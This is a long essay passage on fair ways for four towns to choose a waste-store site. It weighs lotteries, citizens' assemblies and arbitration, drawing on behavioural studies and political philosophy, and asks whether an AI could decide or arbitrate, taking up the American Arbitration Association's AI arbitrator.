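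A man born in December surely had a legitimate complaint, even though nobody meant him harm. An AI could treat a town unfairly in the same way, through a bias that nobody intended or knew about.

### What to tell the loser

According to Vredenburgh, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann holds that a lottery gives everyone, including the losers, a reason they can accept, which is that each of them had a real chance of winning. On his account, a loser who is told "you could easily have won" should be able to recognise that this is true.

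Spiekermann would therefore prefer a fresh draw to an old one, even if the odds were the same. Suppose the towns discover that a railway company once drew lots among them for a station, and they agree to use the forgotten result to decide who gets the store. As far as any of them knows, their chances are equal. But if the losing town had done better in the old draw, it would have had a railway for 150 years and would now be a very different place. So it is hardly true that the town as it is now could easily have won, as it plainly could have if the draw had been made this morning with balls tumbled in a drum.

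The losing town would still have the store, but its council could tell residents that nobody had judged their town to matter less than the others.

### Agreeing that it's a tie and refusing the coin

On all of these accounts, a lottery seems reasonable when the arguments are evenly balanced, but many people disagree when they have to make the choice.

Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, told Dutch students about a hospital that had room in intensive care for only one of two people critically injured in a car crash. The patients were a 69-year-old woman who had done nothing wrong and a 32-year-old man who had caused the crash but had longer to live. In one group of students, 59% judged the arguments for saving each patient equally strong. Another group read that a doctor recommended tossing a coin because the arguments were equal, but only 17% of them chose to do so.

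Keren and Teigen then asked a similar pair of questions about what would be fairest, and about several other decisions. The kidney case was a choice between a younger patient and an older one with a better chance of a successful transplant.

| Decision | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Crash: most appropriate action | 59% | 17% |
| Crash: fairest action | 76% | 36% |
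| Kidney transplant | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to see a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The gap was clear when lives were at stake, but there was no reliable difference in the last two cases. So people object to deciding by coin only when the decision matters, and the waste store matters to the towns.

The word "coin" accounts for part of the resistance. In another experiment with the crash, 30% chose to toss a coin, but 67% chose to "use a random device" and 78% to give both victims an equal chance. Students liked the principle much more than the act of carrying it out. A council that finds broad support for "giving every town the same chance" should probably expect less support when it holds the lottery.

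People became more willing to use the coin when the alternatives looked worse. When the story stressed that two doctors were each determined to save a different patient, support for the coin rose from 23% to 48%. In a version of the kidney case, the coin's average rating rose from 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient to 5.5 when one patient was the doctor's distant relative. Stone's theory predicts this, because a lottery is more useful when bad reasons are likely to affect the decision. But even with a relative involved, participants rated the coin only as highly as the other options.

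The evidence closest to the towns' problem comes from Switzerland, where the economists Felix Oberholzer-Gee, Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey asked a large representative sample how the country should choose sites for nuclear waste. Keren and Teigen report that only 26% found a lottery acceptable. People preferred negotiations, the existing procedure (which needed parliament's approval) and even a decision by foreign experts. Bouacida and Foucart (2022) report in *Rituals of Reason* that only a market mechanism did worse than the lottery.

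The Swiss seem to have objected less to letting foreign experts choose the site than to leaving the choice to chance. This is mildly encouraging for an AI, which would also be an outsider with no home near any of the sites and would also decide by weighing evidence. But the survey dates from the 1990s and included no question about machines, and other studies have found that people like a binding decision less when an algorithm makes it.

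Survey respondents have no money at stake, so Bouacida and Foucart ran an experiment with real payments. They told 1,324 online workers that half of each group would receive a $1.60 bonus, and had them vote on how to choose the winners. One option was always a lottery based on whether the next day's winning numbers in a state draw were odd or even. For some participants, the alternative was a rock-paper-scissors tournament, and for others it was a contest to guess which paintings one of the researchers preferred. Overall, 61% voted for these contests over the lottery. When the alternative was an arbitrary calculation that was plainly not a test of merit, only 43% preferred it to the lottery.

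The contests were not really tests of merit either. Participants' expectations of how well they would do did not correlate with how well they did, and on average they did not believe that any procedure gave them better odds. They seem to have wanted something that at least looked like a reason for winning. As Elster put it, "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." Penalty shoot-outs in football are one such ritual. The authorities introduced them because they disliked how Italy had won its 1968 European championship semi-final against the Soviet Union, which was on a coin toss. Keren and Teigen argue that penalties also depend mostly on luck but look like a test of skill.

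Public institutions share this reluctance. Bouacida and Foucart note that American law forbids administrative agencies from using random devices to make decisions, and that French-speaking Belgium gave up random allocation to popular secondary schools within about a year of a 2009 reform, after critics called it the "lottery law". Courts have not always opposed lotteries, though. After a shipwreck in 1841, a judge held that the crew of an overcrowded lifeboat should have drawn lots to decide who went overboard, presumably because he did not trust the sailors to choose on the merits.

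### Who holds the coin

Who carries out a draw also affects how fair people think it is. *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* (Furrer, Wilson and Gilbert, 2025) reports 11 studies with 5,925 people. Losers thought the process less fair when their opponent had called and flipped the coin than when they had done so themselves. Winners thought it less fair, and felt guiltier, when they had flipped it themselves. In one of the first studies, the stakes were a snack for every correct answer in a task or a hand in ice water for every wrong one (Young, 2025, *Losing a coin toss makes it feel less fair*).

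Both groups seem to have felt that the person with the coin could influence how it landed. Explaining that chance had also picked the flipper didn't help. Losers who gave a reasoned response rated the process fairer than those who gave their gut reaction. In his dissertation, *An Illusion of Unfairness about Random Outcomes* (2022), Furrer found that people could weaken the illusion further by thinking about how things might have turned out differently. This fits Spiekermann's advice to tell losers that they could easily have won.

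Bouacida and Foucart's lottery was also more popular when participants had some control over the draw. When they could choose their own sequence of odd and even numbers, 11% more of them voted for the lottery, although the choice did not affect their chances. So the towns would do better to have each council draw its own ball than to have one mayor draw for everybody. This would cost nothing, and it would not be deceptive as long as no one claimed that it improved the odds.

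### Could an AI keep out only the bad reasons?

An AI that weighs the towns' submissions doesn't have Stone's sanitizing effect, because it uses reasons. Its supporters hope it will do better by using the good reasons and ignoring the bad ones.

We can extend Stone's test to an AI. Suppose the good reasons would improve a decision by some amount G and the bad ones would make it worse by B. A committee that uses both improves the decision by G − B. A lottery uses neither and improves it by 0, so it is better than the committee when B is greater than G. An AI that uses a fraction g of the good reasons and lets in a fraction b of the bad ones improves the decision by gG − bB, so it is better than the lottery only when gG is greater than bB.

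Reasons can't be measured in units, but we can still make a rough comparison. While an unsafe site is still an option, G is enormous, and even a somewhat biased AI would be much better than a draw. Once only equally good sites remain, G is close to zero, and almost any bias makes the AI worse than a draw.

A lottery is much easier to check for bad reasons than an AI, because anybody can look into the drum and count the balls. To check an AI, the towns could remove their names from the submissions, or swap details that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. These tests would catch some problems, but a map identifies a town without its name, and house prices reveal which town is poor. From the same data, the AI might propose the poorest town because its land is cheap, which some people would call a good reason, or because it assumes that poor residents complain less.

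The AI would have no family living next to one of the sites to bias its choice. But *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) discusses what happens when one algorithm replaces many separate deciders, some of whom had good criteria and some biased or arbitrary ones. Ten planning officers have different prejudices, so a town that does badly with one may do better with another. If all ten offices use the same model, its mistakes could affect the same towns every time.

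The most promising way to screen reasons is for the towns to do it themselves, by giving the AI an explicit rule of the kind that Du's models applied without error. But the rule would also exclude good reasons nobody had thought of, so the towns would lose some of the flexibility that made an AI attractive.

Without such a rule, the AI may leave part of the decision to chance. Du's models sometimes changed their choice when they received an identical request. Neither Broome nor Stone would defend this as a lottery, because nobody has fixed the probabilities or even knows what they are. The losing town would also receive a page of fluent reasons for a result that a second run might have reversed. People like rituals of reason, and an AI can always supply an explanation, so they might well accept its decision more readily than an honest draw.

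### Letting an AI narrow the choice and a draw make it

The towns can use both an AI and a lottery. Vredenburgh's argument is a good guide to combining them, although she writes mainly about loans, jobs and medical treatment.

Many institutions use a cut-off to turn an algorithm's score into a decision. If a bank requires a credit score of 620, it lends to a person with 621 but not to a person with 619, although the two may be equally likely to repay. Vredenburgh's main objection, which would apply even if the scores were perfectly accurate, is that a cut-off gives some people with a real claim no chance at all. She imagines a patient with moderately serious kidney disease in a country where every hospital gives scarce kidneys to the most severe cases. The patient would benefit greatly from a transplant but will never reach the front of the queue, so getting one is, in Broome's words, "never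 on the cards".

Vredenburgh argues that the strongest claim shouldn't always win, because the rules that determine whose claim is strongest are partly arbitrary. Another way of classifying a disease might have been just as reasonable and put a different patient first. But an equal chance for everyone would be unfair to people with stronger claims, who have relied on the published rules. She therefore recommends a weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims better chances but leaves the others some chance. She treats fairness as a reason to use this lottery, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

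Vredenburgh accepts that letting the strongest claim win is most natural when there is only one decision to make, so her argument is weaker for a single waste store than for a series of decisions. Suppose the regional authority then uses the same model to find sites for a prison, an incinerator and a lorry depot. A town with cheap land and few residents might come out as the best site each time, by a narrow margin, and end up with all four. A cut-off would produce this result quite consistently, whereas a weighted lottery would probably spread the burden.

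One way to combine a score with a draw is a weighted lottery, described by MIT News, in which the amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the model is. Chance would play little part if the AI were confident that one site was much better than another, but the draw would be closer to even if the difference were smaller than the AI's likely error. Another method, which Vredenburgh also discusses, is to build several models with different criteria and pick one at random. The towns could do this with two respectable rules, such as minimizing total harm and minimizing the harm to whoever is worst affected. Each town with a claim would have some chance of escaping if at least one rule spared it, though not necessarily the chance its claim deserved.

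The simplest method is to screen first and then hold a draw with equal chances. Vredenburgh notes that a cut-off is fair if everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none. In the siting case, the AI would help identify the safe sites, and the towns would draw lots among those. This is close to what Rawls's quasi-pure procedural justice requires.

For one store and four suspicious councils, an even draw seems better than a weighted lottery. If an AI sets the weights, its bad reasons can still affect the result. A prejudice might raise a town's chance of getting the store from a third to a half, and nobody could detect this from a single draw. With an even draw, the towns only have to check the AI's judgement about safety, which they can compare with measurements. Keren and Teigen's results also suggest that residents would accept the draw more readily once they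 had seen the arguments end in deadlock.

A drawback of an even draw is that it ignores every difference among the safe sites, including the landfill that one town already has. It also makes the safety threshold matter a great deal. A town whose site fails the safety test is left out of the draw, so each council would have a good reason to hire a geologist who could find a flaw in its own site.

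## What gives a randomly chosen assembly the right to decide for everyone?

The towns could draw lots for the people who decide, rather than among the safe sites, and let those people settle the matter by argument and vote. This method, called sortition, would allow differences such as the existing landfill to count. City states in ancient Greece and medieval Italy used it to fill public offices, and governments now use it to recruit citizens' assemblies. Suppose the four towns have 40,000 adults between them and draw an assembly of 40. Nobody elected these 40 people, and it isn't obvious why everyone else should obey them.

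### From the invitation to the vote

Organisers usually first send invitations to random addresses, and most people decline. According to Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025), only 3% of the people invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly agreed to attend, and 70% of those selected turned up. For British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, the figures were 7% and 63%.

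The people who accept tend to be older and better educated than those who don't, and more of them are men. So organisers make a second, stratified draw. They divide the volunteers by traits such as age, sex and education, and draw from each group until the assembly's make-up matches the population's. Suppose half of the towns' adults have degrees, but 500 graduates and only 200 non-graduates volunteer. If 20 seats go to each group, each graduate has a 1 in 25 chance of selection and each non-graduate has a 1 in 10 chance. The organisers would be giving up equal chances among volunteers to make the assembly more representative of the towns.

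The members then hear evidence, discuss it and vote. In June 2023, Blais, Daoust and colleagues ran an assembly of about 100 residents in Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, which they describe in *Losers’ Consent in a Deliberative Assembly* (2025). It considered four possible reforms of local elections and spent three hours on each. A political scientist explained the reform and the main arguments for and against it. Members asked questions, talked in groups of ten to twelve with a facilitator, reconvened in full session and voted by secret ballot. Harder subjects can take much longer. The French convention on the end of life brought 184 people together for nine weekends, according to *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens’ Convention* (Reuchamps, Reber and colleagues, 2024).

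Stone valued lotteries because they keep all reasons out of a decision. Sortition uses a lottery only to choose the members, so nobody can get a seat through money, charm or party loyalty. The members can then decide for good reasons, such as the findings of the geological survey, or for bad ones. If each town has ten seats, the thirty members from three towns can agree to put the store in the fourth, just as three councils could have done. The assembly is an improvement only if its members are willing to judge the sites on their merits. It would probably help to have them vote on the criteria before anyone has seen the surveys.

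Most assemblies only give advice. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports that the French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and changed or watered down another 37%. DemocracyNext's *From recommendations to implementation* describes how members of a permanent assembly in Paris met politicians and officials three times and wrote a bill with them. An assembly that chose the site for the towns would have more power than either.

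### Replacing Congress with thirty assemblies

*The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero (2021), proposes giving this kind of power to permanent legislatures of randomly chosen people. Thirty of them would take over most of the US Congress's work, each covering one subject, such as energy or immigration. Each would have 300 members, drawn by lot from all adult citizens, serving three-year terms. A hundred would be replaced each year, so newcomers would always work alongside experienced members. Anyone could refuse to serve, but Guerrero suggests paying members around $500,000 a year.

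A legislature would meet for two sessions a year. Its members would set the agenda, hear from experts, activists and people the decision affects, and go home to discuss the options at public meetings. They would then draft a law, invite comments on it and vote. Depending on the version, they could enact it alone or would need the agreement of the executive or another legislature. In his 2024 book, *Lottocracy*, Guerrero changed the proposal to twenty legislatures of 450 members each and the minimum pay to $100,000.

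Guerrero's case against elections begins with voter ignorance. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so people have little reason to study policy. But they can't hold their representative to account if they don't know what the representative is doing or whether it is any good. Powerful interests can then get what they want from politicians without voters noticing. Members of a single-issue legislature would have the time and the pay to learn one subject properly, and they would have no campaign to finance.

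This argument is mainly about results. If good results alone gave an assembly the right to rule, they would give the same right to experts, or to an AI that made better decisions. So supporters of sortition also appeal to everyone's equal chance of being chosen and to the assembly's resemblance to the population.

### An equal chance of office

*What If We Fired All the Politicians?* (Next Big Idea Club) uses the slogan "one person, one lottery ticket" to express the idea that nobody has a better claim to govern than anybody else. *Lottocracy*, Greene's (2026) review of Guerrero's book, reports Guerrero's estimate that each person would have about a 12% chance of serving in their lifetime. This must include state and local bodies, because the national legislatures would take only 3,000 new members a year, or 180,000 in sixty years, which is fewer than one in a thousand American adults.

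The towns' assembly would also give each adult about one chance in a thousand of being chosen. Spiekermann wanted to be able to tell the loser of a lottery "you could easily have won", but that wouldn't be true of a resident who wasn't chosen here. The odds aren't quite equal either. The philosopher Niko Kolodny points out, in Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, that a person with a trust fund can accept a three-year term much more easily than one who runs a small shop or looks after a sick grandparent.

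A more basic objection is that an equal chance of power is very different from equal power. The philosopher Lachlan Umbers defends universal suffrage against proposals like Guerrero's, partly on grounds of equality. Kolodny calculates that about 99.997% of citizens would have no direct influence over policy at any given time, whereas voters have some, because they choose which party governs. Guerrero replies that ordinary voters have hardly any influence now, and that representatives have far more power than everybody else under both systems. But Kolodny has a good counterexample, in which a state chooses its rulers by lot when they turn eighteen and lets them rule for life. Everyone would have had the same chance of ruling, but this would hardly count as political equality.

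The objection is weaker for a single decision, because residents who accept an assembly's choice of site still elect their councils, and the councils can refuse to convene another assembly. But an equal chance of office is at most part of what gives the assembly its right to decide, because residents would also have an equal chance if one of them were drawn by lot to choose the site alone.

### Resemblance

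Forty people have a better claim than one because they can resemble the towns' residents. *Lot and Democratic Representation* (Zakaras, 2010) takes up John Stuart Mill's question of whether Parliament ever looked at an issue through the eyes of a working man. It didn't, and Zakaras thinks that even well-meaning elites would have missed things, because their worries differ from those of poor people. In the siting dispute, a councillor who drives everywhere may never notice that children walk to school along the road the lorries would use. Elected bodies are still unrepresentative in this way. Kolodny notes in Boston Review that the median member of the US Congress has more than twelve times the net worth of the median household.

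A randomly selected assembly may not resemble the population, especially if it is small. If 5% of the towns' adults live beside one of the possible sites, a simple draw of 40 people will miss all of them about 13% of the time. With a draw of 300 this would almost never happen. Stratifying helps, but only with the few traits the organisers use. Even if the assembly has the right share of non-graduates, for example, those who volunteer may be much more interested in politics than those who don't. How to judge whether an assembly is representative enough has had surprisingly little attention, according to *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023).

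People seem more willing to accept a decision they dislike when a citizens' assembly that closely mirrors the population has recommended it. In late 2022, Germann asked 1,308 Irish residents to read about a plan to pay every adult €200 a week and replace most other benefits. Parliament always decided against what the respondent wanted. Some read that it had decided alone, and others that a citizens' assembly had first recommended the same decision. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised both the perceived fairness of the process and acceptance of the decision by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fairly large effect.

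When graduates were over-represented by only 5 percentage points, the gain in fairness fell to 0.09 and the gain in acceptance fell to 0.05, which was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Graduates showed no detectable preference for an assembly with too many graduates. When people who disagreed with the respondent about the plan were over-represented by 5 points, the gain in fairness was 0.08, and at 20 points there was no gain.

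The researcher told respondents the exact size of each bias. Residents seldom know such figures about a real assembly, and Germann notes that the Irish media hardly discussed the middle-class bias of the 2016–18 assembly. Information about the real membership of Luxembourg's climate assembly made little overall difference to whether people there would accept its proposals. In the towns, composition will probably matter most after a decision, when people on the losing side check who the members were.

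The political philosopher Cristina Lafont raises an objection that applies even if the assembly starts as a perfect cross-section of the towns. Some members change their minds after several weekends with hydrologists, which is the purpose of the exercise, but they then no longer think as the other residents do. A resident who disagrees with the verdict can't tell whether she would have joined the majority if she had been there. Lafont argues that this resident would have to defer blindly to people she did not choose and can't remove.

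One reply to Lafont is that people already accept verdicts from juries, which are small groups of strangers. Residents also defer less blindly if the assembly publishes its evidence and reasons for them to check. A referendum on the assembly's decision would answer Lafont more fully, but in the siting dispute it would let three towns outvote the fourth again. The towns would do better to ask residents beforehand whether they want an assembly and will obey it. Residents would then be deferring to a procedure they had chosen, but the assembly's authority would come partly from their consent and not only from its resemblance to them.

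### Resistance to capture

Guerrero defines an official as captured if he or she uses the office to advance the interests of the powerful at the expense of good or responsive policy. Sortition makes some kinds of capture harder. Members don't owe their seats to donors or a party, they don't have to worry about re-election, and a company can't court them years in advance because nobody knows who they will be.

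Once the members of an assembly are drawn, everybody knows who they are, so people can try to corrupt them. In a comment on Yoram (2024), *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition*, Simon Threlkeld, who has long advocated decisions by randomly chosen juries, says he thinks members on three-year terms could receive bribes, investment tips and offers of comfortable jobs. He prefers short service. Yoram replies that members who serve only briefly depend on the professionals around them. Guerrero would monitor members and make their salaries conditional on avoiding prohibited contacts and gifts. But as Kolodny says, similar rules could also protect elected politicians, so they don't give much reason to prefer sortition.

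Capture through advisers is harder to prevent. *How can we accept 'our' decisions?* (Yamaguchi, Hata and Inoue, 2024) cites Umbers among the critics who discuss whether bureaucrats and lobbyists would dominate inexperienced members. A waste company that can influence which geologists speak to the assembly doesn't need to bribe anyone. Kolodny adds in *Boston Review* that an industry threatened with regulation could flood the agenda with other proposals to distract the assembly.

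Guerrero would require experts to state their credentials and disclose conflicts of interest, and officials might choose them at random from a database. He would also create separate assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to oversee the rules, including those about who may speak. These measures probably make the problem smaller, but they also move it to whoever decides which experts belong in the database. A dispute between four towns is simpler, because each council can nominate an expert and question the other three experts.

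### What the losers think

In 2020 and early 2021, Germann and colleagues ran an earlier version of the Irish experiment with 1,309 people, and the decision again always went against them. This time the assembly sometimes recommended what the respondent wanted, and parliament or a referendum then overruled it. On a scale from 0 to 10, an assembly whose advice prevailed raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58. An overruled assembly raised fairness by 0.45 and had no detectable effect on acceptance. It made no difference whether politicians or voters overruled it.

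People accepted a loss more readily when the assembly had opposed them than when it had sided with them and been ignored. That is encouraging for the towns, which would be bound by their assembly's choice. But holding a referendum had a larger effect than holding an assembly, raising fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2, perhaps because a referendum gives everybody a say.

Yamaguchi and colleagues went further in a Japanese experiment and removed elections. In March 2020, they had 2,398 people read that an imaginary national assembly had passed either a plan for education about natural disasters or a 10% environmental tax. They varied who sat in the assembly and asked people to rate their acceptance of the decision from 1 to 5.

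| Who decided | Disaster education | Environmental tax |
|---|---|---|
| Elected politicians, as now | 3.99 | 2.64 |
| Randomly chosen citizens in the upper house only | 3.38 | 2.62 |
| Randomly chosen citizens in both houses | 3.26 | 2.48 |
| Experts in both houses | 3.26 | 2.56 |

Elected politicians did clearly better with the popular policy, but the four decision-makers did not differ significantly with the tax. The waste store is a burden, like the tax, so these results suggest that the choice of decision-maker may not matter much to the town that has to take it. However, only 45% of respondents could say afterwards who had made the decision, and they may have preferred the system they already knew. An earlier Norwegian experiment about spending oil revenue, which Yamaguchi and colleagues summarise, found that people accepted experts' decisions most readily and those of randomly chosen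 people least.

Blais and colleagues found no relationship between how often members of the Longueuil assembly lost votes and how satisfied they were with its conduct. Members voted on four reforms, and 59 of the 101 who completed the final survey had lost at least once. Only two people were dissatisfied, and each had lost just one vote. Four of the seven who had lost three times were very satisfied.

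It was an easy test, though, because the assembly had no mandate, the reforms were not very controversial, and the members were volunteers with an unusual interest in politics. They received $250 and lunch, and none of them risked having a waste store built near their homes. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the residents who did not attend would have accepted the results.

Luxembourg's climate assembly provides better evidence about people who did not take part. Paulis reports that agreement with the assembly's proposals was the strongest predictor of whether people would accept them, but people who disagreed were more accepting if they thought the process legitimate and fair. This is only a correlation. Greene also worries that, under Guerrero's system, people who still disagreed would have no party to vote for and no obvious way to turn a mass movement into a change of policy.

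### Could an AI take the assembly's place?

An AI can't claim the authority that comes from an equal chance of office. If it chooses the site, residents have an equal chance of being the decider only because they all have no chance, like the subjects of a king. The AI also doesn't have to live with the decision. A member of the assembly lives in one of the four towns and may end up with lorries passing her house. This biases her, but it also means that she imposes on others only a risk that she shares.

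Resemblance looks more promising, because an AI could interview all 40,000 adults instead of listening to 40. If everybody answered, there would be no sampling error, and the AI interviews that Fulay and colleagues tested did make people feel more heard. But people who ignore an assembly's invitation may well ignore an AI's too. The interviews would also record what residents think before they have studied the evidence. If the AI then predicted what they would think afterwards, the losing town would have to defer to a discussion that never happened as well as to a verdict. Rawls's point that somebody must actually carry out a fair procedure also counts against this.

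Kolodny raises another difficulty in his criticism of Guerrero in Boston Review. If ordinary people are ignorant about policy, he argues, a legislature should treat what they say only as information about their lives, and good social research could supply that without them. He thinks this overlooks people's wish for their own judgements to affect political decisions. An AI model of the residents has the same weakness. It may record that a farmer worries about his well, and even predict how he would vote, but the farmer has not judged anything. A resident in the assembly can also change the question, for example by asking why the towns need only one store.

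A model is also harder to check for bias than an assembly, where anyone can count the graduates and complain that there are too many, as Germann's respondents in effect did. The towns could hold back some of the interviews and test whether the AI predicts the views of poor residents as accurately as those of rich ones. That would measure how well it predicts people's views, but not how much weight those views had in its choice of site.

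The third ground, resistance to capture, applies only partly to an AI. An AI has no campaign to finance and doesn't need a job after leaving office. It can also read every technical report in full, so a lobbyist can't exploit fatigue or inexperience. But much of an assembly's protection comes from the fact that nobody knows its members in advance and a company would have to win over many of them. If the towns announce which model they will use, each council can test submissions on a copy until it finds the one that works best. The company that operates the model has even better opportunities to influence it. And if the AI relies on reports from the waste industry's geologists, the industry can influence it through them, as it could an assembly.

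If the towns decide to use an AI, they could still draw 40 residents by lot to hear the evidence and write the rule for choosing among the sites, and have the AI only apply it. Du's models did this without error when the rule was explicit. The residents would make the judgements, and everyone could see who had made them. But this leaves the AI with little authority of its own, and if the rule is precise enough, a clerk with a map could apply it instead.

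## What makes an arbitrator's decision binding, and could an AI be the arbitrator?

An arbitrator has a simpler claim to obedience than a citizens' assembly does. The parties to a dispute choose their arbitrator and promise to accept the ruling, whereas an assembly's members decide for thousands of people who never chose them. If the four councils could choose an AI and promise to accept its ruling, they could give a losing town a fairly good reason to obey it.

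### From the agreement to the award

The councils would first sign an agreement that states the question, the rules for answering it and their promise to build the store wherever the arbitrator decides. The arbitrator has no power beyond this agreement. If the agreement covers only the choice of site, the arbitrator can't order the towns to share the cost of a new road.

They would then choose the arbitrator together. Often an institution sends a list of names, and each side strikes out the names it objects to and ranks the rest. This is harder with more than two parties. In the Dutco case of 1992, France's highest civil court threw out an award because two companies had to share one appointment to the panel while their opponent made its own. A town that expected to lose could make a similar complaint if the other three outvoted it on the choice of arbitrator.

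The arbitrator must disclose anything that might suggest bias. In *Commonwealth Coatings* (1968), the US Supreme Court set aside an award because an arbitrator had not revealed that he had earned about $12,000 in consulting fees from a contractor involved in the dispute. Nobody had accused him of favouring the contractor. If the arbitrator were an AI, the company behind the model would have to make the disclosure, and the waste firm might be one of its customers.

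Each side then presents its evidence and answers the other's, and the arbitrator issues a written award, usually with reasons. Courts will enforce it without hearing the case again. The New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 countries have joined, governs awards made abroad. Under its Article V, a court may refuse to enforce one only if:

- a party had no legal capacity to agree to arbitration, or the agreement was invalid;
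- a party did not receive proper notice or could not present its case;
- the award decides something outside the agreement;
- the choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed;
- the award is not yet binding, or a court in the country where it was made has set it aside;
- the enforcing country does not allow arbitration on that subject; or
- enforcement would violate that country's public policy.

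A wrong decision is not among the listed grounds for refusing to enforce an award. Many countries have similar rules for domestic awards, which would cover a dispute between four neighbouring towns. So if the arbitrator misread a geological survey, the losing town would probably still have to take the store.

### Raz's arbitrator

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz used arbitration to explain authority in general. He argued that an arbitrator should decide based on reasons that already apply to the parties, which he called dependent reasons. For the towns, these include the state of the rock, the number of people along the lorry route and anything they owe one another. An arbitrator who chose a site to help a friend's haulage business would be failing in that duty.

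The award then replaces those reasons, so the losing council can't go back to its worries about the river. Doing so would defeat the purpose of the arbitration, since the parties went to an arbitrator because they couldn't agree on how to weigh such concerns.

Raz thought the parties may ignore an award if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turns up. He also distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. If somebody adds up thirty numbers, the total could be wrong by thousands and nobody would notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the mistake is obvious, even if it is tiny. People could refuse to obey clearly mistaken awards without reopening every dispute, because they can spot a clear mistake without going through all the arguments again.

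This rule would be useful for an AI arbitrator. If its award relied on a borehole that nobody had drilled, the towns could quickly prove the error. It would be much harder to show that the AI had misjudged how much weight to give a school against a river, and a council that rejected the award on that ground would be rearguing its own case.

### Would the towns do better by obeying?

According to Raz's normal justification thesis, a person normally has authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to you by treating that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons yourself.

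If each council acts on its own judgement, it will probably refuse the store, and the towns will end up without one. Obeying an AI would get the store built, so an AI seems to pass the test easily. But obeying a human arbitrator or a lottery would also get it built, so this argument gives the towns a reason to obey some procedure without giving them a particular reason to choose an AI.

For its decision to bind the towns, the AI would have to follow the relevant reasons better than the alternatives do. The towns could test part of this by giving it the files from old siting decisions and comparing its choices with what engineers later found underground. They have no similar way to check its judgment about whether a town with a landfill has already done its share, so even an excellent record on geology would not show that the AI is good at judging fairness.

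Raz's thesis also applies to each town separately, and the losing town is the difficult case. Raz meant all the reasons that apply to a person, including moral ones. If only its own interests counted, the losing town would do better by refusing the store. But it may have a duty to take a burden that somebody has to take, and its council is badly placed to judge this impartially. An AI could help the town do what it ought to do, even though the town would be worse off.

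Raz later added that the matter must be one where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. His test doesn't require the parties to have chosen the authority, which is one reason it is controversial when applied to politics. This is less of a problem in arbitration because the parties choose the arbitrator.

### Two against one

The political scientist Martin Shapiro was more interested in how arbitration looks to the loser. In *Courts* (1981), he started from what he called the triad, in which two people who can't settle a quarrel ask a third to help. This seems fair to both until the third person decides, and then the loser may see it as two against one.

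Consent is the best protection against this. In early Roman procedure, as Shapiro describes it, the parties agreed on both the rule that would govern their case and the person who would judge it, which made it hard for the loser to claim that the judge and the winner had conspired. Courts in larger societies can't wait for everyone to agree, so they use law in place of an agreed rule and an official in place of a chosen judge. The loser is told that the law required the result and that the judge was only doing her job. But if the loser thinks the law favours the other side, or that the judge serves a government with its own interest in the case, the dispute looks like two against one again.

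An AI that one side had chosen, bought or built would look partial before the hearing started. Suppose the largest town proposes a particular model. The other three can't tell whether the largest town tried several models on the case and picked the one that spared it. The losing town will also suspect the waste company if the company pays for the system, or a ministry that wants the store finished quickly if the ministry trained the system. The AI might be impartial in every case, but the losing town would have little reason to believe it.

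Arbitration often deals with partisan appointments by letting each side name one member of a panel. Each town could name a model, but the models might differ less than the towns expected. GPT and Qwen both usually favoured the largest total in Du's tests, so a panel that included both would probably lean that way whichever towns appointed them. The towns would come closer to the Roman arrangement if they agreed on one model and a written rule, and tested the model together before anyone filed a submission.

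### The American Arbitration Association's AI

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, began offering an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. At first it was only for two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards. The association now also offers it for commercial cases.

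The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which an AI summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. The parties never see the analysis or the draft. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it, and *AI Arbitrator* emphasises that a human always decides the outcome.

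Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews and finalises. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After issuing the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

Whether the human or the AI decides these cases depends on how often the human changes the result. The parties can't see this because they receive only the final award, but the association could publish the reversal rate without revealing anything about individual disputes. A rate of one draft in five would show that the review matters, while one in a thousand would mean either that the AI was remarkably good or that the arbitrators were approving its drafts without properly checking them.

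The method of appointment is also odd, because the AI selects which human arbitrator from the association's roster will review its work. A party can object to the arbitrator for bias or lack of diligence, and the association will then remove that person. The rules contain no similar procedure for objecting to the model. Either party can refuse to use the AI at the start, and if they had already agreed to bring the dispute to the association, it then goes to ordinary arbitration. Once both have accepted, they can withdraw only together.

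There is little evidence yet about how well this works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026. The American Arbitration Association advertises that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but these figures did not originally come from real disputes. They appear in its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* from October 2025, before the launch, which attributes them to "early testing".

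The towns couldn't use the service anyway, because it accepts only two parties.

### An award with invented sources

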